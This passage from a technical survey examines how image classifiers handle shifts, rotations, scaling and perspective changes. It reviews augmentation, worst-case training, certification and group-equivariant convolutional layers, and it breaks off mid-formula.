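Their main claim, that one pixel significantly changes the features of about 40% of images in the best models, comes from the last column. This overstates the problem for classification, because the test looks up the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same category. Many of those pictures may be almost equally close, so a tiny change in the features can change which one is picked. The label columns are more relevant here, and they show that AFC's guarantee does not hold with a realistic border.

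Shifman and Weiss also propose a fix that needs no retraining. It scores every slightly smaller crop of an image with a fixed function and classifies the highest-scoring one, so an image and its shifted copy usually yield the same crop. For DINOv2, this raised the share of predictions that stayed the same under every one-pixel shift to 98.7%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Patches and positional encodings

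A vision transformer typically divides an image into patches of 16x16 pixels, and its first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers. This amounts to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Shifting the image by exactly 16 pixels moves each patch's content intact to the neighbouring patch, but shifting it by one pixel changes the content of every patch. Gruver and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed to a transformer's sensitivity to shifts, and found that this patch step contributed the most.

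The attention layers that follow treat the patches as an unordered set, so shuffling them only shuffles the output. Attention alone therefore can't distinguish a face from the same face with its patches rearranged. To restore the order, the transformer adds a positional encoding to each patch, usually a learned list of numbers for each place in the grid. This ties the features to absolute position. Rotating the image by 90° then causes two mismatches, because each patch's content is turned and the patch gets the encoding of a different place.

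In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) tested how much the encoding matters by training small transformers on upright images only. One version used learned encodings, and the other derived them from the similarity between patches. The table gives accuracy on rotated test images.

| Test images | Rotation | Learned | Similarity-based |
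|---|---|---|---|
| rendered digits | 15° | 66.3 | 86.2 |
| rendered digits | 90° | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| simple shapes | 15° | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| simple shapes | 45° | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| clothing (FashionMNIST) | 15° | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| clothing (FashionMNIST) | 30° | 32.8 | 23.8 |

The similarity-based encoding does worse on shapes and clothing at larger angles, although Santomauro and colleagues say in their abstract that it consistently does better. They don't tabulate accuracy for upright images, so part of its lead at small angles may be unrelated to rotation. The encoding clearly affects the result, but neither version is close to rotation-invariant.

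### Measuring what networks learn

Training can supply some of the equivariance that the architecture lacks. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) tested for this in AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet with a 43% error on unchanged images. Lenc and Vedaldi transformed the image, then inserted a correction layer that moved each feature to its matching position and mixed the channels with small linear filters. They trained a separate correction for each transformation and each network depth. If a simple correction restores accuracy, the features must have changed in a predictable way.

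| Transformation | Error without correction | Corrected after layer 1 | Corrected after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-right flip | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| upside-down flip | 75% | 43% | 51% |
| rotation by 90° | 75% | 44% | 53% |
| shrinking to 71% | 61% | 45% | 50% |

The correction after layer 1 recovered nearly everything, so the early features keep the information about a rotated picture. In the earlier example, a response that leaves the vertical-edge channel appears in a horizontal-edge channel, where the rest of the network isn't set up to use it. AlexNet's uncorrected error of 61% on rescaled pictures contradicts Lenc and Vedaldi's claim that it had also learned to be invariant to rescaling. Their method identifies the problem but doesn't fix it, because one must know which transformation to correct.

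Motyka measured the same property without training any corrections, by correlating the transformed feature maps of an image with the feature maps of the transformed image. In the early and middle layers, the correlation under rotation was much higher when he matched each channel with whichever channel correlated best with it than when he matched it with itself. This suggests that networks learn rotated copies of their filters, although picking the best of many channels will always produce some correlation by chance.

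He then trained small networks on digits in four orientations and compared them with networks trained on upright digits. The early and middle layers were about equally equivariant in both, and only the last layers differed. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, by Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, reports much the same result. Their networks trained on randomly rotated digits reached over 98% accuracy, but the individual channels in the inner layers became no more equivariant during training. Networks trained this way seem to acquire invariance near the output, where it is more likely to be tied to the particular categories in the training data.

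Gruver and colleagues measured sensitivity to very small transformations. For an infinitesimal transformation X, such as the beginning of a rotation, they take the Lie derivative:

```
L_X f(x) = d/dt [ exp(tX)⁻¹ · f(exp(tX)·x) ]     at t = 0
```

The formula measures how fast the output of the network f changes when the image is transformed slightly and the transformation is then undone on the output. Class scores have no orientation to undo, so the formula gives the rate at which the scores themselves change. The derivative is zero for an equivariant network. By the chain rule, it can be split into contributions from each layer.

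Across 410 pretrained classifiers, the more accurate networks were also less sensitive to shifts, rotation and shear. Convolutional networks had no significant advantage over transformers of the same accuracy. Adding BlurPool to a ResNet-50 helped, but larger models, more data and better training recipes helped more. Motyka found convolutional networks more equivariant to shifts than transformers in their inner layers, but comparable at the output.

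In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main cause for all three. That may be right for tiny movements, because a very small rotation moves each part of the picture almost as a shift would. But aliasing can't explain why the edge filter fails after a quarter turn, because that failure involves no downsampling. We can therefore conclude little from their result about the large rotations that reduce accuracy most.

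### Why invariance doesn't carry over between classes

If a network learned rotation as a general rule, seeing some objects in every pose would help it recognise others in poses missing from its training data. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this on MNIST digits rotated to evenly spaced angles. They trained networks on everything except the upright copies of one digit, such as 5, and tested them on those copies. When the digits were rotated to eight angles, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did far worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

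The explanation relies on the fact that training an extremely wide network is equivalent to kernel regression. A kernel measures the similarity between two images, and the prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. In the infinite-width limit, the architecture determines the kernel, and training doesn't change it.

Take two images with labels +1 and −1, each in N poses, and arrange all the poses in a ring so that the labels alternate. Assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring. The eigenvectors of the similarity matrix K are then waves around the ring, and the fastest wave, +1, −1, +1, −1, is the list of labels y itself. If image i, with label +1, is missing from the training set, a standard identity gives the error of its prediction:

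```
error = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ)
```

Here λ_N is the eigenvalue of the fastest wave and the mean runs over all eigenvalues. The prediction has the correct sign if the error is below 1.

Let w be the similarity between two poses of the same image and c the similarity between images of different classes. Each image has similarity 1 to itself. With two poses per image, the eigenvalues are 1 + w + 2c, 1 − w (twice) and λ_N = 1 + w − 2c.

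| w (same image) | c (different classes) | Error | Prediction (should be +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the top row, the missing pose looks more like the other class than like its own image in another pose, and the prediction is wrong. The lower rows illustrate Perin and Deny's two conditions for success: the classes must be sufficiently distinct, and the known poses must be close enough together to resemble one another. In all three cases the training set contains every pose of the other class, but the regression only compares images with those poses and learns no rule about rotation from them.

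The exception is an architecture with the right symmetry, for which w approaches 1. The eigenvalue 1 − w then approaches zero, so the mean of the inverse eigenvalues grows without limit and the error vanishes. Perin and Deny show that this happens for wrap-around shifts in a convolutional network with global average pooling, whose kernel has the same value for all shifted copies of an image.

Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change during training. The theory still matched trained fully connected networks reasonably well on rotated digits. It fits worst for convolutional networks with global average pooling, which made remarkably small errors on pairs of rotated digits. Perin and Deny can only speculate that this happens because rotated copies share local structure. This is a serious gap in the theory because many photograph classifiers, including ResNet-50, use such pooling.

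Kvinge and colleagues also found that their networks trained on rotated digits extracted more rotation-invariant features from unfamiliar kinds of images than untrained networks did. Learned rotation invariance therefore seems to transfer poorly rather than not at all.

### Architecture or upright photographs?

The flips are good evidence that training data matter. AlexNet, like the newer networks in Maheshwari's tests, tolerated left-right flips far better than upside-down ones. Nothing in the structure of a convolution favours either, so the difference must come from training. Kvinge and colleagues trained four kinds of network to classify ships seen from above, where no orientation is standard. Networks first trained on ImageNet, where most objects are upright, ended up with less rotation-invariant features than networks of the same kind that started from random weights, though the evidence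 from the final class scores was less clear.

Other experiments vary the architecture while keeping the data fixed. When Perin and Deny left out one position from a set of shifted digits, a convolutional network with global average pooling made no errors at that position, while a network with a fully connected last layer generalised poorly. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues reduced VGG-16's sensitivity to shifts by changing only its final layers.

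The two explanations are therefore compatible. The architecture determines which transformations a network can handle without examples, which for a standard convolutional network are at best shifts, and the training photographs determine which others it learns. Examples of a few classes in unusual poses are unlikely to be enough, since each class seems to need its own closely spaced set. For rotation, that set has to cover only one dimension, the angle. Perin and Deny's theory covers only finite groups, but the same reasoning suggests that the six dimensions of the affine group, or the eight of the projective group, would require vastly more examples.

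## Does training on transformed images solve the problem?

Training on transformed images largely solves the problem if the transformations are known in advance and the goal is high average accuracy. In a 2026 comparison on characters and sketches, data augmentation reduced the accuracy gap between original and transformed test images to at most 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy is lower still under the most damaging transformation, and training doesn't guarantee accuracy on transformations outside the range it used.

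### Random copies and coverage

Augmentation rarely means storing a larger training set. Each time the training program loads an image x, it draws a random transformation g from a chosen range, and the network learns from g·x with the label y unchanged. Training then minimises the average of

```
ℓ( f(g·x), y )
```

over images and transformations, where ℓ is the usual classification loss. This works with any architecture and costs nothing extra at test time.

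Covering the range of transformations during training is difficult because the number of cases multiplies with each added parameter, as it does in a grid search. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps of 64 images. Each of the 50,000 training images therefore appeared about 100 times, with a new random transformation each time. The last column shows how fine a grid those 100 versions could fill.

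| Parameters | Example | Grid points at 10 values each | Values per parameter from 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rotation | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | affine map without shifts | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 8 | homography | 100,000,000 | 1.8 |

A network doesn't have to train on every image in every pose, because images of the same class resemble one another. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each class supplies about 500,000 transformed versions. That is enough to cover all combinations of about 27 values for each of four parameters, but only five values for each of eight. Perin and Deny's experiments with missing poses showed that training on one class in a given pose helps much less with other classes in that pose.

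The training loss covers only the chosen range of transformations, so nothing in training controls the predictions outside it. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can’t have it all*, measured the effect with the rate of invariance, the share of test images that keep their predicted label after a random rotation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on images rotated by up to 60° had a lower rate of invariance under large rotations than one trained on images rotated by up to 180°. An equivariant network with an invariant last layer is provably invariant to every transformation in its group, whatever images it was trained on.

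### Augmented and equivariant networks compared

Lindner and colleagues tested retrained models on original images and on randomly rotated, sheared and scaled copies. Their test sets were MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and TU Berlin (sketches of objects). The equivariant model was a steerable convolutional network, whose filter responses change in a known way when the image rotates.

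| Test set | Model | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | augmented | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| EMNIST | augmented | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| EMNIST | equivariant | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| TU Berlin | augmented | 42.4 | 40.7 |

Augmentation nearly closes the gap on all three. The equivariant network does slightly better on transformed EMNIST images, by 1.8 points, and Lindner and colleagues report that equivariant architectures were the best of the retrained methods overall. All the retrained models, including the equivariant ones, learned from transformed images, so the 1.8-point lead is what equivariance adds to augmentation and is weak evidence of how equivariance would do alone.

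Another retrained method learns an energy function and searches for the transformation that minimises it. The method scored lower than plain augmentation on every test set, with 75.6% on transformed EMNIST and 31.2% on transformed sketches.

These conditions favour augmentation. The experimenters knew which kinds of transformation to expect, and none involved perspective. The classifier received the sketches as sequences of pen positions, which can be rotated without resampling. Lindner and colleagues concede that augmentation can be preferable to their training-free methods, which scored lower, if the transformations are known and retraining is feasible.

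### Training on the worst case

A rare but damaging transformation contributes little to the average loss. Worst-of-k training, which Engstrom and colleagues used with k = 10, learns only from whichever of k random versions has the highest loss. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml add a second term, a regulariser, which penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the transformed image:

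```
random copies    ℓ( f(g·x), y )
worst of k       max ℓ( f(gᵢ·x), y )
regularised      max ℓ( f(gᵢ·x), y )  +  λ · max D( f(gᵢ·x), f(x) )
```

Each maximum is taken over the k sampled transformations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when the image is upright and 0.6 when it is rotated. Both predictions are right, but D is 0.31. If the network gave 0.6 both times, D would be zero. The regulariser therefore penalises only inconsistency, and the first term is still needed to make the predictions correct.

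They tested these methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of street-level photographs of house numbers. The worst case is taken over the same grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift, with angles up to 30°. Standard training here already includes small random shifts and mirrored copies.

| Training | SVHN, original | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
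| standard | 95.5 | 18.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| random copies | 94.0 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| random copies, regularised | 96.2 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| worst of 10 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| worst of 10, regularised | 96.1 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| equivariant network, standard | 96.1 | 25.1 | 93.4 | 16.9 |
| equivariant network, random copies | 95.1 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 71.6 |

Adding the regulariser to training on random copies raises worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points and slightly beats worst-of-10 training, which takes much more computation. Raising k from 10 to 20 roughly tripled the training time for little gain. Following the gradient to find bad transformations worked better than sampling them. With a regulariser based on squared differences, gradient search reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.9% for worst-of-10. This is surprising because the same search is a poor way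 to attack a trained network.

Yang and colleagues tuned λ on the same test accuracy they report, which slightly inflates the results with regularisation. They found improvements over a wide range of λ, so tuning is unlikely to explain the effect.

Their conclusion that regularised training matches or outperforms networks designed for equivariance calls for more caution. The equivariant network in the table, a G-ResNet44, is equivariant to quarter turns, shifts and reflections. The test uses rotations of up to 30°, none of which is in the network's symmetry group except the rotation by 0°. The comparison therefore shows that the wrong symmetry is no substitute for training on the right transformations, but not how a network equivariant to small rotations would perform. Even so, the G-ResNet44 was somewhat more robust than the standard network when neither had been trained on rotated images.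 Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, likewise found rotation-equivariant networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues prove that worst-case training need not lower accuracy on the original images. They divide all images into separate sets, each containing the versions of one underlying image, and assume that the label doesn't depend on the version. An invariant classifier, which ignores pose, can then make the best prediction for each set. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss therefore also has the lowest ordinary loss.

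Regularised worst-of-10 training raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 95.5% to 96.1%, which fits the theorem, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 90.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain on SVHN to the natural variation in the orientation of house numbers. The theorem also assumes sets that don't overlap, whereas practical training rotates every image by up to 30°. A photograph already tilted by 20° can therefore end up at 50°, outside the variation in the original data, and the network uses some of its capacity on poses that the clean test never contains.

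### A trade-off with pixel attacks?

A pixel attack changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε, in whatever pattern does the most harm. Kamath and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness to rotations and shifts and robustness to these attacks. As they trained networks on wider ranges of random rotation, the networks' predictions became more robust to rotation but less robust to pixel attacks. After training on rotations of up to 180°, a standard VGG16 network changed its label for more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images under an attack with ε = 2/255 of the brightness range. Group-equivariant networks showed the same trade-off.

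Conversely, networks trained against stronger pixel attacks became less stable under random rotations and shifts on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks first on shifted images and then against pixel attacks, the second stage undid the gains of the first. The researchers didn't apply both kinds of training at once, so the later training may simply have overwritten the earlier.

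Kamath and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that the trade-off is inevitable. In their artificial data, one feature x₀ agrees with the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and d further features each carry a faint trace of it. A pixel attack of size 4/√d can reverse all the faint traces. A rotation moves the faint features around in steps of m positions and leaves x₀ in place. If a classifier is right with probability at least 1 − η under every attack of that size, the theorem bounds its accuracy under random rotation:

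```
(1 − m/d)(1 − η)  ≤  accuracy  ≤  1 − (m/d)(1 − η·p/(1 − p))
```

Kamath and colleagues let p approach 1/2 and η approach 0, so both bounds approach 1 − m/d. When m = d/2, this limit is 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

But no classifier satisfies those conditions. Leaving the image unaltered counts as an attack of size zero, so the classifier must be right on at least 1 − η of unaltered images. The proof also shows that this share is at most η·p/(1 − p). Both bounds can hold only if η is at least 1 − p, so when p is near 1/2, η cannot be much below 1/2. When p is larger, a classifier can do well under both pixel attacks and rotation. With p = 0.95 and many faint features, one that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time under either. The evidence for a trade-off therefore has to come from the experiments.

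*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) supports their finding, reporting that classifiers trained only on features that resist pixel attacks were less robust to spatial transformations, even when the architecture was designed for spatial robustness. By contrast, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that convolutional networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant branches withstood pixel attacks significantly better than standard ones, without any training against such attacks. This is compatible with the results of Kamath and colleagues, because they widen the range of training transformations within each architecture, while the 2025 experiments change the architecture. Equivariance by itself need not make a network more vulnerable to pixel attacks, and the loss of robustness seems to come from heavy augmentation.

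### Certifying a whole range

Testing a grid of transformations can miss a harmful one between the grid points. Certification proves that a network's answer stays correct for every transformation in a continuous range. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) do this by bounding each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the rotation angle. They sample some angles and cover the rest using a limit on how fast the brightness can change. A verifier carries these bounds through the network and certifies the image if the correct class must always score highest. On small samples of test images, their tool Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST digits for all rotations within 30° of upright, which equals the network's clean accuracy. It took 0.4 seconds per image, while an earlier tool needed 211 seconds for the same result. On CIFAR-10 it certified 65%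 within 10°, compared with 74% clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it certified 18% within 5°.

Changes of perspective are much harder to certify. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, produced the first such certificates for projective transformations by modelling a camera that turns or moves in front of a flat scene. When the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, they could certify 76% of MNIST digits. The share fell to 25% at 5° and to zero at 10°. For a network that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. A network may still classify an uncertified image correctly, since loose bounds can also prevent a proof. With one MNIST network, Cohen and colleagues raised the certified share from 86% to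 98% just by dividing the range of angles into steps of 1° instead of 6°. Durand and colleagues recommend the same kind of splitting for large camera movements, so their MNIST network is probably more robust at 10° than the result of zero suggests.

### Do the inner layers become equivariant too?

Suppose training did produce an exactly invariant network. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that under one main condition every layer of such a network must be equivariant, even though nobody designed it that way. The condition, called identifiability, is that two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as reordering the neurons, ignoring neurons that do nothing or duplicate others.

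Mirror reflection shows why this is true. Mirroring the image has the same effect on the first layer as mirroring each of its filters. If the network is invariant to mirroring, it must compute the same function with the mirrored filters as with the originals. Identifiability then implies that the mirrored filters are the original filters in a different order. Each filter is therefore either symmetric or paired with a mirrored copy, and mirroring the image swaps the responses within each pair. The same reasoning determines how each later layer responds.

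Shahverdi and colleagues looked for this structure in small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. During the second half of training, they penalised differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. In networks with tanh activations, the first-layer filters were mostly symmetric or came in mirrored pairs, sometimes with the sign reversed. They then tried to predict the first layer's responses to a mirrored input from its responses to the original. For the tanh classifier, the typical error was 8% for left-right mirroring and 48% for upside-down flips, which were not used in training.

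The theorem implies that a useful tanh network can be only approximately invariant to rotation by arbitrary angles, however long one trains it. The hidden symmetries of such a network are reorderings and sign changes, and each layer has a finite number n of them. Repeating any one of them n times restores the original arrangement. Every rotation is a smaller rotation repeated n times, so if the network were exactly invariant, no rotation could change the first layer's responses. On ideal, continuous images, that layer could then respond only to the average brightness of each ring around the centre, which is far too little to recognise most objects.

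The theorem doesn't yet apply to most image classifiers. It requires identifiability, which hasn't been proven for deep networks with ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, and the proof doesn't cover skip connections, which every ResNet has. It also requires exact equivariance, whereas augmentation makes a network approximately equivariant on images like those in the training set. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier experiments, in which training on rotated digits made the last layers more invariant but hardly changed the inner ones. It also doesn't establish whether it is better to learn equivariance from data or to build it into the layers. Shahverdi and colleagues note that building it in can save parameters, data and computation.

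## How can convolution be made equivariant to affine and projective maps?

A convolutional layer is equivariant to a group of transformations if it applies a copy of its filter transformed by each member of the group and indexes each response by that transformation. For quarter turns, this takes four copies of each filter, and the equivariance is exact. The affine and projective groups are continuous and unbounded, so a program can only sample them. Networks built on these groups so far are either approximately equivariant or equivariant only within a limited range of transformations.

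### Quarter turns

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) brought group convolution to deep learning. Its simplest example is the group of all combinations of whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. Each member g of this group consists of a position and one of four orientations.

The first layer lifts the image from the plane to the group. For every g, it transforms the filter F by g, multiplies its weights by the pixels of the image I under them and adds up the products:

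```
(I ⋆ F)(g) = Σ I(y) · F(g⁻¹y)          summing over all pixels y
```

If g is a pure shift by u, then g⁻¹y is y − u and the formula is ordinary convolution. The quarter turns add three more response maps for each filter. The four copies of the earlier example's edge detector respond to edges whose bright side is on the right, bottom, left or top. The table gives each copy's total response to the vertical edge and to the same image after a clockwise quarter turn.

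| Image | right | below | left | above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| turned | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Each total moves to the next column. The pattern within each map also rotates, so the column of ones in the "right" map becomes a row of ones in the "below" map.

After lifting, the network holds one number for every position and orientation, so the filters of the next layer need a weight for every position and orientation too. With M for the lifted responses, that layer computes

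```
(M ⋆ F)(g) = Σ M(h) · F(g⁻¹h)          summing over all h in the group
```

Here g⁻¹h is the pose of h relative to g, and the filter therefore responds to features in a particular relative pose. Suppose a filter adds the response in its own orientation to the response one quarter turn further clockwise. Ignoring positions, and setting negative responses to zero as the common ReLU function does, it gives these results:

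| Pattern | Input (right, below, left, above) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| top-left corner of a bright square | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 1 |
| the same corner, turned clockwise | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| narrow vertical bar | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Only a corner produces a 2, and turning the corner moves the 2 by one place. Keeping only the largest response after the first layer would have reduced both the corner and the bar to a 1. Cohen and Welling tested this on rotated digits. Their network that discarded orientation after every layer misclassified 3.2% of the digits, compared with 2.3% for the one that kept orientation until the end.

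The proof of equivariance copies the one for shifts. Transforming the input by v replaces M(h) with M(v⁻¹h), and writing k for v⁻¹h gives

```
Σ M(v⁻¹h) · F(g⁻¹h) = Σ M(k) · F(g⁻¹vk) = Σ M(k) · F((v⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = (M ⋆ F)(v⁻¹g)
```

This is the original output, transformed by v. The proof uses g⁻¹h where the proof for shifts used the difference between two positions.

The other parts of a network need only small changes. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it preserves equivariance. A layer must add the same bias to the responses of all four orientations of a filter. Keeping only every second position breaks equivariance to one-pixel shifts, as it does in an ordinary network, but not to quarter turns. Taking the maximum over all positions and orientations at the end makes the output invariant.

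Tracking orientation also takes more computation. An ordinary layer with K channels in and K out has K² small filters. A layer equivariant to quarter turns needs 4K², because each filter needs weights for four orientations. Cohen and Welling halve K to bring the number back to K², but the layer then reads 2K maps and writes 2K maps, which takes about four times the arithmetic of the original layer. The "negligible computational overhead" in their abstract is true only in comparison with an ordinary layer that also reads and writes 2K maps.

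Quarter turns are convenient because they map the pixel grid onto itself, so turning a filter only rearranges its weights. A 45° turn would require resampling. Cohen and Welling acknowledge that their method works only for discrete groups, and that listing every transformation may not be feasible if the group is large. With only ten values for each parameter other than the shifts, every filter would need 10,000 copies for affine maps and a million for homographies.

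### Steerable filters and continuous rotation

Rotation by arbitrary angles has an elegant solution. A filter is steerable if every rotated version of it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of filters. The simplest example measures how fast brightness changes in the direction θ:

```
F_θ = cos θ · F_x + sin θ · F_y
```

The horizontal and vertical responses therefore determine the response at every angle. A layer can store these two responses instead of a separate map for each angle. When the image rotates, the vector formed by the two responses rotates by the same angle.

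Applying a nonlinear function to each component of an arrow can break rotation equivariance. For example, ReLU turns the arrow (3, −4) into (3, 0), which has length 3. After a quarter turn the arrow is (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, with length 5. Networks with such features can instead apply the nonlinear function to the arrow's length, which rotation doesn't change. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) classifies equivariant networks by their groups, and several of the networks it lists handle continuous rotation.

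The same method fails for scaling. The weighted sums of a finite set of small filters all fit inside some disc, so they cannot reproduce a filter that has been enlarged beyond it. Affine and projective maps include scaling, so they need another approach.

### Maps that change area

On a continuous group, the sum over pixels in the lifting layer becomes an integral of I(x) · F(g⁻¹x) over the plane. This integral is not equivariant if the group contains maps that change area. For example, a 3x3 filter of ones gives a response of 9 on a bright 3x3 square whose pixels have value 1. If the image doubles in width and height, the square becomes 6x6 pixels and the doubled filter that fits it has 36 ones, so the response is 36, whereas an equivariant layer would give 9 again.

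MacDonald and colleagues prove that the uncorrected formula is equivariant exactly for transformations that leave all areas unchanged. Rotations, shifts and shears pass this test, while scaling and perspective fail it. Their correction multiplies the filter by the factor by which g⁻¹ changes areas near x:

```
(I ⋆ F)(g) = ∫ I(x) · F(g⁻¹x) · area(g⁻¹, x) dx
```

The factor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of g⁻¹, which is the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives. In the example, g doubles widths and heights, so g⁻¹ halves them and the factor is 1/4. The corrected response is 36/4 = 9.

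The factor is constant across the image for an affine map but varies for a homography. For the perspective map with w = 0.05x + 1, the factor is 1/w³. At x = 20 this is 1/8, the product of the quarter width and half height found earlier.

To prove that the corrected layer is equivariant, transform the image by v and substitute x = vz:

```
  ∫ I(v⁻¹x) · F(g⁻¹x) · area(g⁻¹, x) dx
= ∫ I(z) · F(g⁻¹vz) · area(g⁻¹, vz) · area(v, z) dz       because dx = area(v, z) dz
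= ∫ I(z) · F((v⁻¹g)⁻¹z) · area((v⁻¹g)⁻¹, z) dz            by the chain rule
= (I ⋆ F)(v⁻¹g)
```

The chain rule applies because doing v and then g⁻¹ multiplies areas by the product of the two factors.

Substituting x = gz instead gives a simpler reading of the corrected layer:

```
(I ⋆ F)(g) = ∫ I(gz) · F(z) dz
```

The layer undoes g on the image and applies the unchanged filter to the result, so the exact integral can't exceed the brightest value in the image times the sum of the filter's absolute weights. MacDonald and colleagues warn that the responses may grow without limit, for instance under scaling. That is too pessimistic for the exact integral, but it does apply to the sum over pixels that a program computes in its place. A filter shrunk to a tenth of its width may cover a single pixel, and the area factor then multiplies the product of that pixel and its filter weight by 100.

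As the filter shrinks to a point, its response approaches the brightness at that point times the sum of the weights, so the responses do not fade to zero far from the identity, although standard theory assumes that they do. MacDonald and colleagues prove that the later convolutions are still well defined and equivariant if each filter is zero outside a bounded part of the group.

### Transformations without a logarithm

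The later layers need a weight F(g⁻¹h) for every relative pose g⁻¹h. A continuous group has infinitely many relative poses, so the weights can't be stored in a table, and recent methods instead use a small neural network to compute each weight from a list of numbers describing the pose. The obvious numbers to use are the entries of the logarithm of g⁻¹h, the Lie algebra matrix whose exponential is g⁻¹h, but some transformations have no logarithm because the exponential map doesn't reach them.

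The half-turn combined with a doubling of the height, mentioned earlier, is not the exponential of any real matrix. Its matrix B is diagonal, with entries −1 and −2. If B = exp(A) for some real matrix A, then A commutes with B, because every matrix commutes with its own exponential. Only diagonal matrices commute with a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries differ, so A must be diagonal, with real entries a and d. But then exp(A) has the positive entries eᵃ and eᵈ on its diagonal, while those of B are negative. This argument does not apply to the plain half-turn, because its two diagonal entries are equal. The plain half-turn is exp(πJ), where J is the infinitesimal rotation.

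Other maps also lack a logarithm. A map that rotates the image and then doubles its height has none if the rotation is between about 161° and 199°. Even when g and h both have logarithms, g⁻¹h may not. For example, if g is a quarter turn to the left and h is a quarter turn to the right followed by a doubling of the width, both have logarithms, but g⁻¹h sends (x, y) to (−x, −2y) and has none.

Even where logarithms exist, they are less convenient for affine maps than for simpler groups. Mironenco and Forré (2023) point out in *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms if the transformations commute, as rotation and uniform scaling do. A program can then work with differences between coordinates. For affine maps in general, the sum needs an infinite series of corrections built from Lie brackets, so the program has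 to multiply the matrices and take the logarithm of the result.

### Measuring volume on the group

A convolution on a continuous group is an integral, and it needs a notion of volume that does not change when every transformation in a region is composed with the same further one. This is the Haar measure. For rotations it is simply the angle. For enlargement by a factor s it is ds/s, not ds. Doubling every factor between 1 and 2 gives the factors between 2 and 4, an interval twice as long, but both intervals have the same Haar measure:

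```
∫ ds/s  from 1 to 2  =  ln 2  =  ∫ ds/s  from 2 to 4
```

With ds in place of ds/s, doubling the image would double the layer's output, the same kind of fault as in the lifting layer.

For invertible 2x2 matrices, the Haar measure is the ordinary volume of the four entries divided by the square of the determinant. When the group also includes shifts, the measure for composing on the left differs from the measure for composing on the right.

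A program usually estimates such an integral by averaging over random transformations, drawn so that regions of equal Haar measure are equally likely. This is easy for rotations, but the affine group has infinite total measure, since each doubling of the size adds another ln 2. One therefore has to choose a bounded region, as MacDonald and colleagues did for homNIST, and find a way to sample from the Haar density within it.

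### Filters near the identity

MacDonald and colleagues avoid logarithms by rearranging the convolution:

```
(M ∗ F)(g) = ∫ M(gh⁻¹) · F(h) dμ(h)          μ = right Haar measure
```

The filter now depends on h alone and is zero outside a neighbourhood of the identity small enough for the exponential map to be one-to-one. Every h in that neighbourhood is then exp(ξ) for exactly one small ξ in the Lie algebra, and the program starts from ξ, so it never has to compute a logarithm. The small network that computes the filter takes six numbers as input for affine maps and eight for homographies.

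To sample h, they convert the Haar measure into a density on the algebra, which is a flat space. The density is

```
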